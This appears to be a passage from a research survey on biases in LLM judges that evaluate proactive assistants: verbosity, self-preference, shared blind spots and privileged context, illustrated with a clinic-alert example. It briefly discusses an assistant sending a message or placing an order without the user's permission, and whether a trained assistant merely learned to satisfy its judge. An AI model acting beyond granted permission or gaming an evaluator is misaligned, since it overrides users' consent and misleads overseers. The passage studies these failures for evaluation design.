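A judge that sees each reminder alone treats it as the first of the day. It gives each one a net value of 4 points and approves all ten, for an expected total of 40. The actual total is 50 − 55 = −5, so the user would have been better off with no reminders. Sending four or five would give the best total, 10 points.

With these invented numbers, ordinary validation wouldn't reveal the problem, because human raters who also saw one reminder at a time would accept all ten, and the judge would agree with them. The tester also can't just label the last five reminders as mistakes. If the school's message arrived late in the day, the assistant should have left out an earlier, less important reminder instead.

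*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that users can like a helpful assistant less when it makes suggestions more often. Sixty-five students programmed with an ordinary chat assistant and with one of three proactive versions. Two versions waited at least 20 seconds between sets of suggestions and displayed three at a time. Of the students who used them, 90% preferred the first to the ordinary assistant and 80% preferred the second. The third version waited 5 seconds and displayed five suggestions, and only 47% preferred it. Students called it "distracting" and "annoying".

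All three versions nevertheless improved the students' code. The share of automatic tests it passed was higher than with the ordinary assistant, by 18% and 12.1% for the two versions that made suggestions less often and by 11.6% for the persistent one. An evaluation based on task results would have approved an assistant that most of its users did not prefer. Chen and colleagues also removed some guidance from the persistent version's prompt, which may have made its suggestions worse, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

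The harm from oversteps also accumulates. In the study of 30 participants, trust fell by another 0.44 points when one misaligned action followed another. The judge needs a record of the assistant's past actions to detect either kind of burden. Proactivity-Gym's trust judge and ProPerSim's judge both have one.

### Asking about content, timing and scope separately

Asking separate questions about content, timing and permission might stop a judge from letting good content make up for bad timing or missing permission. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) tests a related idea on retail and airline tasks that users requested. Its judge checks whether the assistant followed the required procedure separately from whether the task succeeded. In some runs the assistant reaches the right result by breaking a rule, much as output C gives the school a useful answer without permission.

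When the researchers stopped counting runs with such violations as successes, the rates for retail tasks changed considerably:

| Model | Success rate | Success rate without violations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Mistral | 0.68 | 0.16 |

Mistral went from second place to last. People who checked 150 of the judge's assessments confirmed 89.3% of them. Asking the judge a separate question can therefore catch many violations that checking the result would miss, at least when the judge has written rules to apply.

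The judge also needs evidence relevant to the question. *GAUGE* (2026) compares judges of conversations in which an assistant carries out a requested task. Overall, 40.2% of the conversations had failed, compared with 20.0% of those accepted by a judge that checked whether the task was resolved under the applicable policy. A judge that couldn't see the task or the assistant's tool use behaved more like human satisfaction ratings, which didn't predict success. In the sample that people rated, 57.3% of all conversations had failed, as had 57.5% of those they found satisfying. Correct content and user satisfaction therefore need to be checked separately.

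Results are less encouraging for unrequested help. Proactivity-Gym instructs the trust judge to distinguish the five aspects rather than rely on a general impression. Yet in all 23 combinations, the average reliability rating was 0.14 to 0.45 points below the average competence rating. The two qualities may go together, but the separate ratings added little information about which assistants differed in them. The small judges that Pei and colleagues tested on acceptance, timing and intensity got all three right for fewer than half of the outputs.

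How a question is worded probably matters more than how many questions there are. The judge can answer "Did the assistant send a message without permission?" from the clinic prompt, but to answer "Would the user trust this assistant?" it has to decide how much permission matters. Timing is only partly a question of fact, because it also depends on things the log doesn't record.

The tester still has to combine the answers, and the 30 participants' choices suggest that no fixed weighting would suit every user. If every wrong depth caused rejection, the judge would reject an assistant that asked the Operator one unnecessary question as well as one that placed the Reviewer's order without approval. If depth were averaged with the other answers, good content could outweigh the unauthorised order. A rule closer to the participants' preferences would reject any action beyond the user's permission,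 whatever its quality, and only deduct points for needless requests for approval.

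## Preference for long suggestions and for the judge's own model

A judge that grades suggestions on the right criteria, such as content, timing and permission, can still be biased by how a suggestion is worded or which model wrote it. Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to score longer text higher when its substance is no better. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own model's output higher than other evaluators would. Either bias can cause one assistant to rank above another that is equally helpful.

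### Correcting scores for length

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested for verbosity bias in models that grade answers to users' questions. They took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded version before the original. A five-item list thus became a ten-item list that made every point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the repetitive version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. All three correctly declared a tie between identical answers, so they could recognise exact copies even though they often missed paraphrases.

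Scores also shift when length changes in less artificial ways. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The baseline's win rate against itself is 50%. Telling the baseline model to be as concise as possible while keeping the necessary information lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and asking it for as much detail as possible raised the rate to 64.3%.

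Their correction uses a regression that predicts the probability P that the judge prefers model m to baseline b:

P = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ]

The first term is the difference between the two models themselves. In the second, ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length adds less. The third term allows for the difficulty γ of each instruction, which may affect the two models differently.

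After fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, the researchers set ΔL to 0 and recalculate the win rate. Suppose two models are equally good, φ is 0.6, and one model's answers are longer by one standard deviation. The longer answers win 61% of the time before the correction and 50% after it.

The correction narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking and one based on people's votes from 0.94 to 0.98. But Claude 2.1 still scored 18.2% when told to be concise and 30.3% when told to be detailed. Either the concise answers had lost useful content or the regression missed part of the bias.

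### Length bias in newer judges

Measurements from 2026 differ on how common verbosity bias still is. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on the questions from Zheng and colleagues' benchmark and found a bias below 0.011 in all of them and below 0.005 in 17. The researchers caution against generalising because they used one set of grading instructions and one way of measuring differences in length.

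Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), which shares its title with the 2024 paper on leniency, compared answers with versions padded with filler. On a scale where 0 means no preference, a Llama judge and two Gemini judges favoured the longer versions by 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter versions (−0.12). Differences in method may explain much of the disagreement with studies that compare ordinary answers, since two such answers rarely differ only in filler.

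Soumik also compared complete answers with truncated ones. All five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. Without this comparison, a judge that simply preferred short text would have looked unbiased.

Part of the judges' apparent preference for length is a preference for content. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected human and model scores for 5,364 summaries and answers to questions. The judges scored longer texts higher, but this association effectively disappeared once the researchers accounted for the human scores. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier research that similarly concluded that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

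Judges trained on human verdicts can be biased towards either long or short text. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Four of them identified the correct solution less often when it was verbose than when it was concise, and the accuracy of one based on Llama 8B fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. The fifth, an older type of model called DeBERTa, was more accurate when the correct solution was verbose, rising from 49.5% to 83.7%.

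Judges that read screenshots may be more prone to favoring long suggestions. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that take images as well as text, and found that a wordier version of the same answer swayed them more than a change in the order of the answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined cases in which the more informative answer was wrong. Judges were right more than 65% of the time when such cases made up 32% of the data, but barely beat random guessing when these cases made up half.

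A judge that favors long suggestions might prefer an alert with a route and a parking tip over a shorter one, even if the screenshot shows that the route leads to the wrong school.

### Why length matters more in a notification

Someone who asks a chatbot a question expects to read the answer, but the user in the clinic hasn't asked for anything and may only have time to glance at the suggestion during the consultation. Every extra sentence takes the user's attention away from the doctor and makes the deadline harder to find. If the phone displays only the first lines of a notification, a polite opening can push the deadline off the screen.

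The right length for a suggestion depends on what the recipient needs in order to act, so a very short text can fail too. "Message from school" takes almost no time to read, but the user still has to open the message, think about the drive and realise that it is nearly time to leave. The human labels used by Pei and colleagues cover both insufficient and excessive help, and in one of their scenarios the acceptable message was two words long.

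Regression is a poor remedy on its own. It estimates how an assistant would have scored if its text had been as long as the baseline's. If an assistant adds three sentences of courtesy to every alert, the length is a real fault, and setting ΔL (the length difference) to 0 would leave that fault out of the score. Silence is also a problem because it has no length, so in a regression that includes both offers and silence, a preference for longer text is hard to separate from a preference for offers, such as the one Llama 3.1 8B showed on ProactiveBench.

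Asking the judge to penalise wordiness may not help much either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had judges and people rate the verbosity of the same texts. The judges' ratings correlated with text length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the people's. A judge whose verbosity ratings follow length this closely might deduct as much for a useful departure time as for an empty courtesy.

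### A padding test for the clinic alert

A tester can check for verbosity bias by giving the judge several versions of alert A. In every version, the assistant only shows a notification, at 14:20 on the same device.

| Version | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated | Message from school. | 3 |
| Original | School: collect by 15:00, leave by 14:35. | 7 |
| Informative | School: collect by 15:00, leave by 14:35. Drive: 25 minutes. | 10 |
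| Padded | Hello! I'm sorry to disturb you, but I thought you would want to know this as early as possible. School: collect by 15:00, leave by 14:35. A timely reminder can make things easier to plan. I hope this helps! | 39 |

The padded version adds courtesy and a general justification, but no fact the user could act on. The drive time belongs in the informative version because it explains the departure time, and a judge could reasonably reward it. Automatic rewriting can mix the two kinds of addition. *One Bias After Another*, for instance, prompts a model to make a solution two to three times longer by adding explanation and context. That works for a mathematics problem with a fixed answer, but context added to an alert could contain new facts.

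The main result is the padded version's score minus the original's, averaged over many alerts. A positive average counts as verbosity bias, because the substance is no better and the user has more to read. An average of zero means the padding did not affect the judge's scores overall, which is not verbosity bias but may still be an error if people score the padded version lower. A negative average is reasonable if human raters lower their scores by a similar amount, but a much larger drop means the judge is biased against length.

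The truncated version tests for the opposite bias. It leaves out the deadline, so it should score lower than the original. A judge that scores it higher probably rewards brevity regardless of content.

The tester also needs to separate the effect of length from the effect of new wording. If a language model writes the padding, the judge may respond to that model's style. The list test by Zheng and colleagues had this problem because GPT-4 both wrote the repetitions and judged them. The tester can control for style by having the same model reword the original alert without making it longer.

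Suppose the judge gives the original alerts an average of 3.6 out of 5, the reworded alerts 3.7 and the padded alerts 3.9. Rewording accounts for 0.1 of the 0.3-point rise, and the other 0.2 counts as verbosity bias. If human raters score the padded alerts 0.4 points lower than the reworded ones, the judge's response to the padding is 0.6 points more favourable than theirs.

The tester should also pad the late alert (B), the unauthorised reply (C) and the café list (D), because a sound judge already gives alert A 5 points and padding can't raise that score to reveal the bias. The padded version of C might add that the assistant answered quickly so that the school wouldn't have to wait, but it mustn't claim that the user gave permission. If the judge rejects the short version and accepts the padded one, the extra words have produced a false approval. For a binary judge, the tester can count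 how many verdicts change in each direction.

The test should use the same format as the benchmark. Most of the earlier studies show a judge two answers side by side, which makes extra detail easy to notice, while many benchmarks for proactive assistants score one output at a time. If the judge compares two versions, it has to see them in both orders. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests with similar answers, even GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in only 65% of cases when the order was swapped.

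### Two explanations for self-preference

Correcting for length leaves other biases in place. In the benchmark that Dubois and colleagues corrected, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the baseline answers and also judged them. Zheng and colleagues had already tested whether models favour their own answers by comparing the models' verdicts with people's. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. However, both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers concluded that their data couldn't settle whether the bias existed.

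One proposed explanation for self-preference is that the judge recognises its own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had models compare summaries of news articles. GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at telling its own summaries from those written by two other models and by people. After training on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were more than 90% accurate. The more reliably a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

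The researchers use "recognition" only for this measured ability and don't claim that a model has any idea of itself. They also say the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. In another experiment, they labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled with their own name. The swap had no clear effect on the other set.

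In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections instead of generated text to avoid the problem of writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know the source. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made the selection. A tester should therefore remove model names from the logs given to a judge, including those in file paths and tool output.

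The other explanation is that judges favour text that is more predictable to them, whether or not they recognise it as their own. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is as a whole, based on the probability a language model assigns to each word. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At the same perplexity, most of these judges treated their own answers and other models' answers alike.

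GPT-4 had the largest self-preference of the judges Wataoka and colleagues studied, though they couldn't obtain perplexities for it. It agreed with people in 94.5% of cases where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of cases where they preferred the other answer. The difference, 0.52, is their bias score. In one example, someone asks for a list of blue items. GPT-4 begins by explaining that it can't see the objects around the user, while GPT-3.5 goes straight to the list. People preferred the direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own, so a judge that favors its own style can also favor unnecessary text.

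Removing model names reduces bias caused by labels, but not bias caused by familiar phrasing. A seven-word alert gives few clues about which model wrote it, and Panickssery and colleagues found that models were much worse at recognizing their own writing when they saw one text at a time instead of two. Self-preference based on style may therefore be smaller for brief alerts than for long answers, though a judge that also reads the assistant's reasoning has more clues.

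### When the judge's own model really is better

A judge that prefers its own model's output may be right. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a win rate can't distinguish bias from superior ability. In Wataoka and colleagues' data, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs that GPT-4 judged, so to agree with them GPT-4 would have had to choose its own answer most of the time.

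In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied self-preference using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where a program can check the answer. They call self-preference legitimate when the judge's own answer is correct and the other is wrong, and harmful when the judge's own answer is wrong and the other is correct. On the mathematics problems where exactly one answer was correct, when the largest Qwen model chose its own answer, that answer was correct 96.57% of the time.

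In the few cases where this model was wrong and its competitor was right, it still showed harmful self-preference, choosing its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on factual questions. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they tended to choose their own answer more often.

A wrong answer may also fool a judge whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, the cause is its inability to judge the question, not self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods exceeded this control.

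The remaining self-preference varies between models. On the mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 32.9% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers a slightly higher one. The largest Qwen model gave its own wrong answers a 54.1% chance, 20 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, but this result comes from only 20 problems. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiments, GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior summaries over its own by 18 to 23 points. This weakens the earlier evidence from summaries, though it depends on the judgement of a newer model, GPT-5, about which summaries were inferior.

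The researchers also disagree about whether written reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict substantially reduced harmful self-preference in mathematics and on factual questions. With the control added, Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent results, including increases for some Qwen models. Having a judge explain its reasoning before giving a verdict is common practice, but it doesn't guarantee protection against self-preference.

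The control matters for proactive suggestions because an assistant and a judge built on the same model may make the same mistakes. Suppose the model fails to account for the 25-minute drive in the clinic example. As the assistant, it sends the alert at 15:00, and as the judge, it approves that timing. It would approve the same alert from any assistant, so it isn't favouring its own text. An assistant built on that model still benefits most, because it makes this mistake more often than the others do. Rewording the alert or hiding its author would not remove this advantage.

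Shared blind spots can also affect the judge's verdict when the assistant makes no suggestion, even though there is no familiar style or wording to recognise. A model that overlooks a user's need as an assistant may overlook it again as a judge and approve the silence.

### Calculating self-preference from a crossed table

To measure self-preference, the tester has each judge score every assistant at the same moments, and has people score the same outputs. Self-preference is then the gap between the judge's scores for its own model and for the others, minus the gap that human raters give:

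self-preference = (judge's score for own − judge's score for others) − (human score for own − human score for others)

The following numbers are invented. Judge X and assistant X run on one model, and judge Y and assistant Y run on another. Each entry is an average score on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Scored by | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Judge Y | 3.9 | 4.0 |
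| Human raters | 4.0 | 3.5 |

For judge X, the calculation is (4.4 − 3.6) − (4.0 − 3.5) = 0.3.

For judge Y, it is (4.0 − 3.9) − (3.5 − 4.0) = 0.6.

Judge X rates its own assistant far above the other, but people also prefer that assistant, so self-preference accounts for less than half of the gap. Judge Y rates its own assistant only 0.1 points higher, but people rate that assistant half a point lower than the other. Judge Y therefore reverses their ranking, and its self-preference is twice Judge X's.

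The two results add up to 0.9 whatever scores the human raters give, because the human gap is added in one and subtracted in the other. A tester without human ratings could therefore still calculate the judges' average self-preference (0.45), but not the self-preference of each judge.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing a judge's support for its own model family with its support for other families can be a misleading test of bias. Judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers from all four, giving 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own output, so the study measures preference for the family. Qwen appeared strongly biased on this comparison, at 0.160, and Yi appeared unbiased, at −0.004, but the judges' figures had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of their families' answers.

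They then compared how different judges scored the same family's answers. Qwen's answers received an average support of 0.620 from the Qwen judge and 0.544 from the other three, a difference of 0.076. The difference was the same for Yi's answers, which received 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the others. All four judges gave their own family's answers more support than the other judges did, by 0.034 to 0.084. Adding people's verdicts to the analysis did not reduce the effect, although the two people whose verdicts the researchers used agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.48.

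Awuni and colleagues also found some support for the explanation that judges prefer familiar text. The judges gave each word or word fragment in text from their own model family about twice the probability they gave those in text from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The researchers don't treat this as proof that familiarity causes the preference, since a text could be both easier to predict and better.

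The formula for self-preference assumes that the judge and the raters use the scale in the same way. Spiliopoulou and colleagues relax this assumption with a regression. In simplified form, it predicts the judge's score as

judge's score = a + β · human score + γ · own + λ · family

Here a is the judge's general leniency, and β is how much its score rises for each one-point rise in the human score. The variable "own" is 1 for the judge's own output and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 for a related model's output and 0 otherwise. γ is self-preference and λ is family preference. If β were 0.5 for judge X, its self-preference would be 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55 instead of 0.3.

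As judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, so using a smaller or older model from the assistant's family as the judge doesn't remove the problem. The effects were small, but a difference of 0.02 on a scale up to 1 mattered when comparing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

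A length preference can look like self-preference in such a calculation. Suppose judge X overrates wordy alerts by 0.2 points, as in the padding test, and assistant X writes wordy alerts while assistant Y does not. Then 0.2 of judge X's 0.3 points may come from length. If assistant X wrote shorter alerts than Y, the same bias could hide some of judge X's self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, although controlling for length barely changed their results.

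For proactive assistants, the tester should calculate self-preference separately for offers and for silence. Self-preference that appears only for offers could come from style, a shared idea of what is helpful, or both. Silence has no writing style, so self-preference there suggests that the judge and the assistant make similar mistakes about when the user needs help.

### One model family in several roles

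A test of a proactive assistant may use language models to write the scenario, play the user, make the suggestion and judge it. If all four models come from the same family, the judge's bias toward that family is harder to detect than when only the assistant and the judge are related.

When a language model writes a scenario, it decides which clues reveal the user's need. An assistant built on a model from the same family may spot those clues more easily because it would have chosen similar ones. If so, its suggestions will be better in these scenarios, and human raters will also prefer them. Subtracting the gap in human ratings therefore can't reveal the advantage, which may disappear on a real phone, where no language model arranged the clues. To detect it, the tester has to run the assistants on scenarios by a different author.

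The simulated user can add to the problem by accepting a suggestion because its wording is familiar. The assistant then carries out the action and the log records the user's consent, which gives a judge reading the log another reason to approve. Suppose the simulated user and the judge each wrongly approve 20% of unneeded offers, and an offer counts as a success only if both approve. If their errors are independent, 4% of unneeded offers would count as successes (0.2 × 0.2). If they make exactly the same errors, the second approval adds no protection and the figure is 20%.

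*Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges favour models trained on data that the judge's own model generated. The effect was stronger for smaller trained models and hard to detect on subjective questions. Both conditions can apply to proactive assistants, because a developer may train a small phone model on suggestions written by a larger one, and whether a suggestion is welcome is partly a matter of taste. The small model can write in a style similar to the judge's even if it has a different name and developer.

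*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family for evaluation and keeping it out of the systems under test. It cautions that some bias may remain because different families learn from overlapping text. A panel of judges from several families is another option, but it doesn't change which models wrote the scenarios or played the user. To find out which role matters, the tester can start with one family in all four roles and replace one role at a time. This takes five runs but misses effects that appear only when two particular roles share a family.

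No published study appears to measure verbosity bias or self-preference in judges that grade proactive suggestions against device context. The closest evidence on self-preference comes from *ProactBench*, which uses conversations. Its judge applies criteria that another model writes before the assistant replies, so they can't be tailored to a particular answer. The benchmark's ranking of models stayed the same when the researchers used judges from other model families and when they changed the model used to curate the test. But this doesn't rule out self-preference, because a judge can give its own model extra points without moving it past a competitor.

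In the user-simulator test by Nathani and colleagues, GPT-5-mini favored the assistant running on Claude over the one running on GPT-5, so any preference for its own model family was too weak to put GPT-5 ahead. Without human verdicts on the same proposals, it is unclear whether such a preference reduced Claude's lead.

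## Judges that see context the user does not have

A judge with no preference for long text or for its own model can still err because of privileged context, which is information the judge has that the user or the assistant lacked when the assistant made the suggestion. For example, the judge may read a full test script that contains later events, preferences the user never stated, or the expected answer.

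### What the assistant, the user and the judge know

At 14:20 in the clinic, the assistant has access to what the device has recorded so far: the appointment, the Do Not Disturb setting, the school's message and the length of the drive. The user hasn't seen the message but knows things the device hasn't recorded, such as what the doctor has just said. The judge has access to whatever the tester puts in its prompt, which could include all of this and what happens later that afternoon.

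These three positions support three different questions:

- Was the suggestion reasonable to make? This depends on what the assistant knew, or could have looked up, at that moment.
- Would the user accept it? This depends on what the user knew, plus what the suggestion itself tells them.
- Did it turn out to be useful? This depends on what happened afterwards.

A judge can grade a suggestion against what the assistant knew, what the user knew, or everything in the script. A developer who wants to improve the assistant's decisions needs the first grade, because the assistant can act only on the information it has. The second predicts how often users will dismiss suggestions, and the third shows whether the suggestions benefit them. A prompt that asks only "Was this suggestion helpful?" doesn't specify which information to use, so a judge that has read the whole script may well use all of it.

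### A reasonable alert that turned out to be unnecessary

Suppose the other parent writes at 14:40 to say that they have collected the child. Alert A is worth 10 to the user if nobody else can go and 0 if somebody else can, and the interruption costs 2 either way. At 14:20, the probability that nobody else can go is 0.8, so the alert's expected value is

0.8 × 10 − 2 = +6

The whole script shows that the other parent went, so a judge that reads it scores the alert 0 − 2 = −2. This judge would score silence higher, at 0, even though silence would leave the child waiting in four out of five such situations.

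The alert remains the better choice even if a needless one does much more harm than 2. For example, a user who sets off at 14:35 misses the rest of the consultation before learning that somebody else is collecting the child. If L is the total harm in that case, the alert's expected value is 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × L, which is positive for any L below 32.

Scoring by outcome works better over many moments. If outcomes in the test are as common as in real life, four in five alerts score +8 and the rest score −2, for an average of +6. But the designers of a simulated test decide how often each outcome occurs. If they add an unexpected pickup to nine scenarios in ten, the average falls to 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, and an assistant that never sends the alert beats one that always does.

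The reverse problem occurs when the user has information that the device lacks. Suppose the school also rang the clinic's reception, and the user has already used the clinic's phone to ask the other parent to go, but the device has no record of either call. The alert is still reasonable given the information available to the assistant, but the user will dismiss it. A judge that reads only the device's record approves the alert, so it grades the assistant's decision correctly but mispredicts the user's reaction. If the tester adds the calls to the prompt, the judge can predict the reaction, but it may then mark the assistant down for ignoring calls it could not detect.

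| What happens | Reasonable at 14:20? | Would the user accept it? | Useful in the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else can collect the child | yes | yes | yes |
| The other parent writes at 14:40 that they have the child | yes | yes | no |
| The user has already arranged the pickup by phone | yes | no | no |

A single "helpful" or "unhelpful" label can't describe the last two rows, so a tester who collects only one label has to say which column it represents.

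### Where the extra information comes from

Privileged context has four main sources, and each tends to distort the verdict in its own way.

| Source | Likely errors | When the judge should have it |
|---|---|---|
| Later events | rejects sound suggestions that proved unnecessary; approves unfounded ones that proved right | to measure benefit over many moments |
| Hidden profile or goal | rejects suggestions that made sense on the available evidence; approves vague ones by filling in the goal | to predict this user's reaction, or if the assistant could have inferred the same facts |
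| Answer key | rejects good help missing from the key; approves matching help the user doesn't want | to check content against facts the assistant had or could have found |
| Device data the user has not read | approves suggestions the user would find puzzling; rejects useful alerts as repetition | to decide whether the suggestion was reasonable |

Later events can make a bad suggestion look good. If the assistant had told the user to leave for the school at 14:00, before any message arrived, it would have had no grounds for it. A judge that has read about the early pickup might still praise its foresight. Hindsight can also affect the human standard, because the ProAgent participants marked their windows of need while reviewing recordings, when they already knew what happened later that day.

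The user knows their own profile and goals, but the assistant usually can't see them. They therefore belong in a prompt that asks whether the user would accept a suggestion, which is why PARE's simulated user knows its own task. A judge can fairly use them to grade the assistant's decision only if the assistant had some way to infer them, which is the purpose of the activity logs in KnowU-Bench. Suppose a profile states that the user never leaves a medical appointment early, but nothing on the phone suggests this. The judge can correctly predict that the user will reject alert A, but it shouldn't count the alert as a failure of reasoning.

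An answer key makes the judge's task easier, but any gaps in the key carry over to its grades. If the key for 14:20 contains only "tell the user to leave by 14:35", an offer to ring the other parent might fail, although many users would prefer it.

Device data the user has not read can make the judge too lenient or too strict. "Leave by 14:35" makes sense to a judge that has read the school's message, but a user who hasn't may wonder why they should walk out of a consultation. A judge that finds the message in the log may also assume the user has read it and reject alert A as a repetition. To prevent this, the log needs to show when the user opened each message as well as when it arrived.

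### Help that draws on data the user did not expect

A suggestion can be correct and well timed and still unsettle the user because of where the information came from. Suppose alert A read, "Sam is 40 km away and can't collect your child. Leave by 14:35." The assistant worked this out from the location that Sam, the other parent, shares with the user's phone. The user may have thought the sharing was for emergencies and not known that the assistant read it. In the judge's prompt, Sam's location is one line of device context among many, and using it looks natural, so the judge's likely error is to approve an alert that would unsettle the user.

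People often agree to broad access without picturing each use, so their permission doesn't settle whether a particular use is appropriate. A model that can state the relevant rule may still break it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) cites two earlier benchmarks, ConfAIde and PrivacyLens, in which models disclosed information against privacy norms they could state correctly. Those models were writing text, and a judge might do better when its only task is to spot the violation. A tester could label each item of context with the user's purpose in sharing it, then ask separately whether the suggestion uses or reveals anything outside that purpose. Only users can say whether those labels match their expectations.

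### MemoProAgent's judge and the correct memory

The question of unexpected data becomes more pressing when an assistant remembers a year of the user's life. *MemoProAgent* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant for smart glasses that speaks when something in view connects with an old memory. In one example, the wearer looks at caffeine tablets, and the assistant reminds the wearer that similar pills kept them awake a week earlier.

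The accompanying benchmark pairs each video clip with a year of invented memories. The memories for each clip average about 618,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and only 0.19% of those tokens justify the reminder. Trained annotators verified the time window in which the reminder is due. An assistant succeeds on a clip if it speaks exactly once, inside that window, and the judge rates the content as good.

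The judge, GPT-4o, receives the reminder, the current video frames and a few facts labelled as "the correct stored memory the assistant should recall". It assesses whether the reminder draws on that memory, is accurate and safe at that moment, and offers something specific that is worth an interruption. The content counts as good only if it passes all three tests. A program, not the judge, checks whether the reminder came inside the window.

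The judge can legitimately see the stored memory here because the assistant also had access to it, although the assistant had to find it first. Without the memory, the judge couldn't tell a real recollection from an invented one, or from a general remark that would apply to anyone, such as "Caffeine can disturb your sleep". LlamaPIE's judge has this weakness, since it can't check whether a whispered name is right.

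The label "correct" has drawbacks, however. A reminder based on another of the year's memories would fail the first test, even if that memory gave an equally good reason to speak. The label also implies that a reminder is due. In the third test, the judge decides whether the reminder is worth an interruption, but having just read that the assistant "should" recall this fact may make it more likely to say yes.

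An experiment with assistants suggests that leaving timing to the annotators was wise. GPT-5.3-Chat succeeded on 96% of 150 clips when it received the correct memory only during the window, but on only 38% when it had the memory throughout, because it often spoke at the wrong moment. A judge that has just read the correct memory might similarly approve a reminder that comes too early, though Zeng and colleagues did not test this.

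The same experiment shows how much harder the decision is for the assistant than it appears from the judge's input. When GPT-5.3-Chat had to find memories with an ordinary search and choose its own timing, it succeeded on 8% of the clips. A judge given two or three relevant facts can't tell how hard it was to find them or to choose the right moment. Its verdict on the content may still be right, but it would be a poor source of advice on why the assistant failed.

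To test whether an assistant stays silent when it should, the researchers removed the relevant memory from the records of 150 clips. The video stayed the same, but nothing in memory gave the assistant a reason to speak, so any reminder was an error and no judge was needed. An assistant that used ordinary search spoke in 77.3% of these clips, and MemoProAgent spoke in 15.3%.

Zeng and colleagues also used the judge's verdicts to train their assistant, which raised its success rate from 37.5% to 42.4%. They argue that it didn't simply learn to satisfy the judge, because early and repeated reminders became less common while the share of clips with at least one good reminder inside the window barely changed (54.6% before, 54.0% after). This is plausible but not conclusive, because the assistant also spoke less often after training (1.06 times per clip before, 0.90 after), and a higher approval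 rate per reminder could have kept that share steady despite fewer attempts.

The judge's first test may also penalize discreet suggestions. Under the prompt, a suggestion can use a memory implicitly, but a reminder counts only if it "surfaces the stored fact itself". "You felt wired last time" clearly passes, but "Tea might be a better choice" may not, even though a wearer standing beside a colleague could prefer it.

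### How ProactBench divides the information

MemoProAgent's judge receives the answer in advance. The conversational benchmark *ProactBench* instead limits what each participant, including the model that writes the grading criteria, can see.

| Role | What it receives | What the limit is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Planner: decides what the user reveals and writes the criteria | the user's profile, the hidden goal and the conversation so far, but not the user's style of writing | criteria that reward matching the user's tone |
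| User agent: writes the user's messages | the planner's orders, the profile and the style; the planner allows at most one main clue per message | a conversation that reveals everything at once |
| Assistant | only the conversation | replies tailored to the criteria or informed by the hidden goal |
| Judge | the conversation, the criteria and the reply, but not the profile or style | scores that depend on tone |

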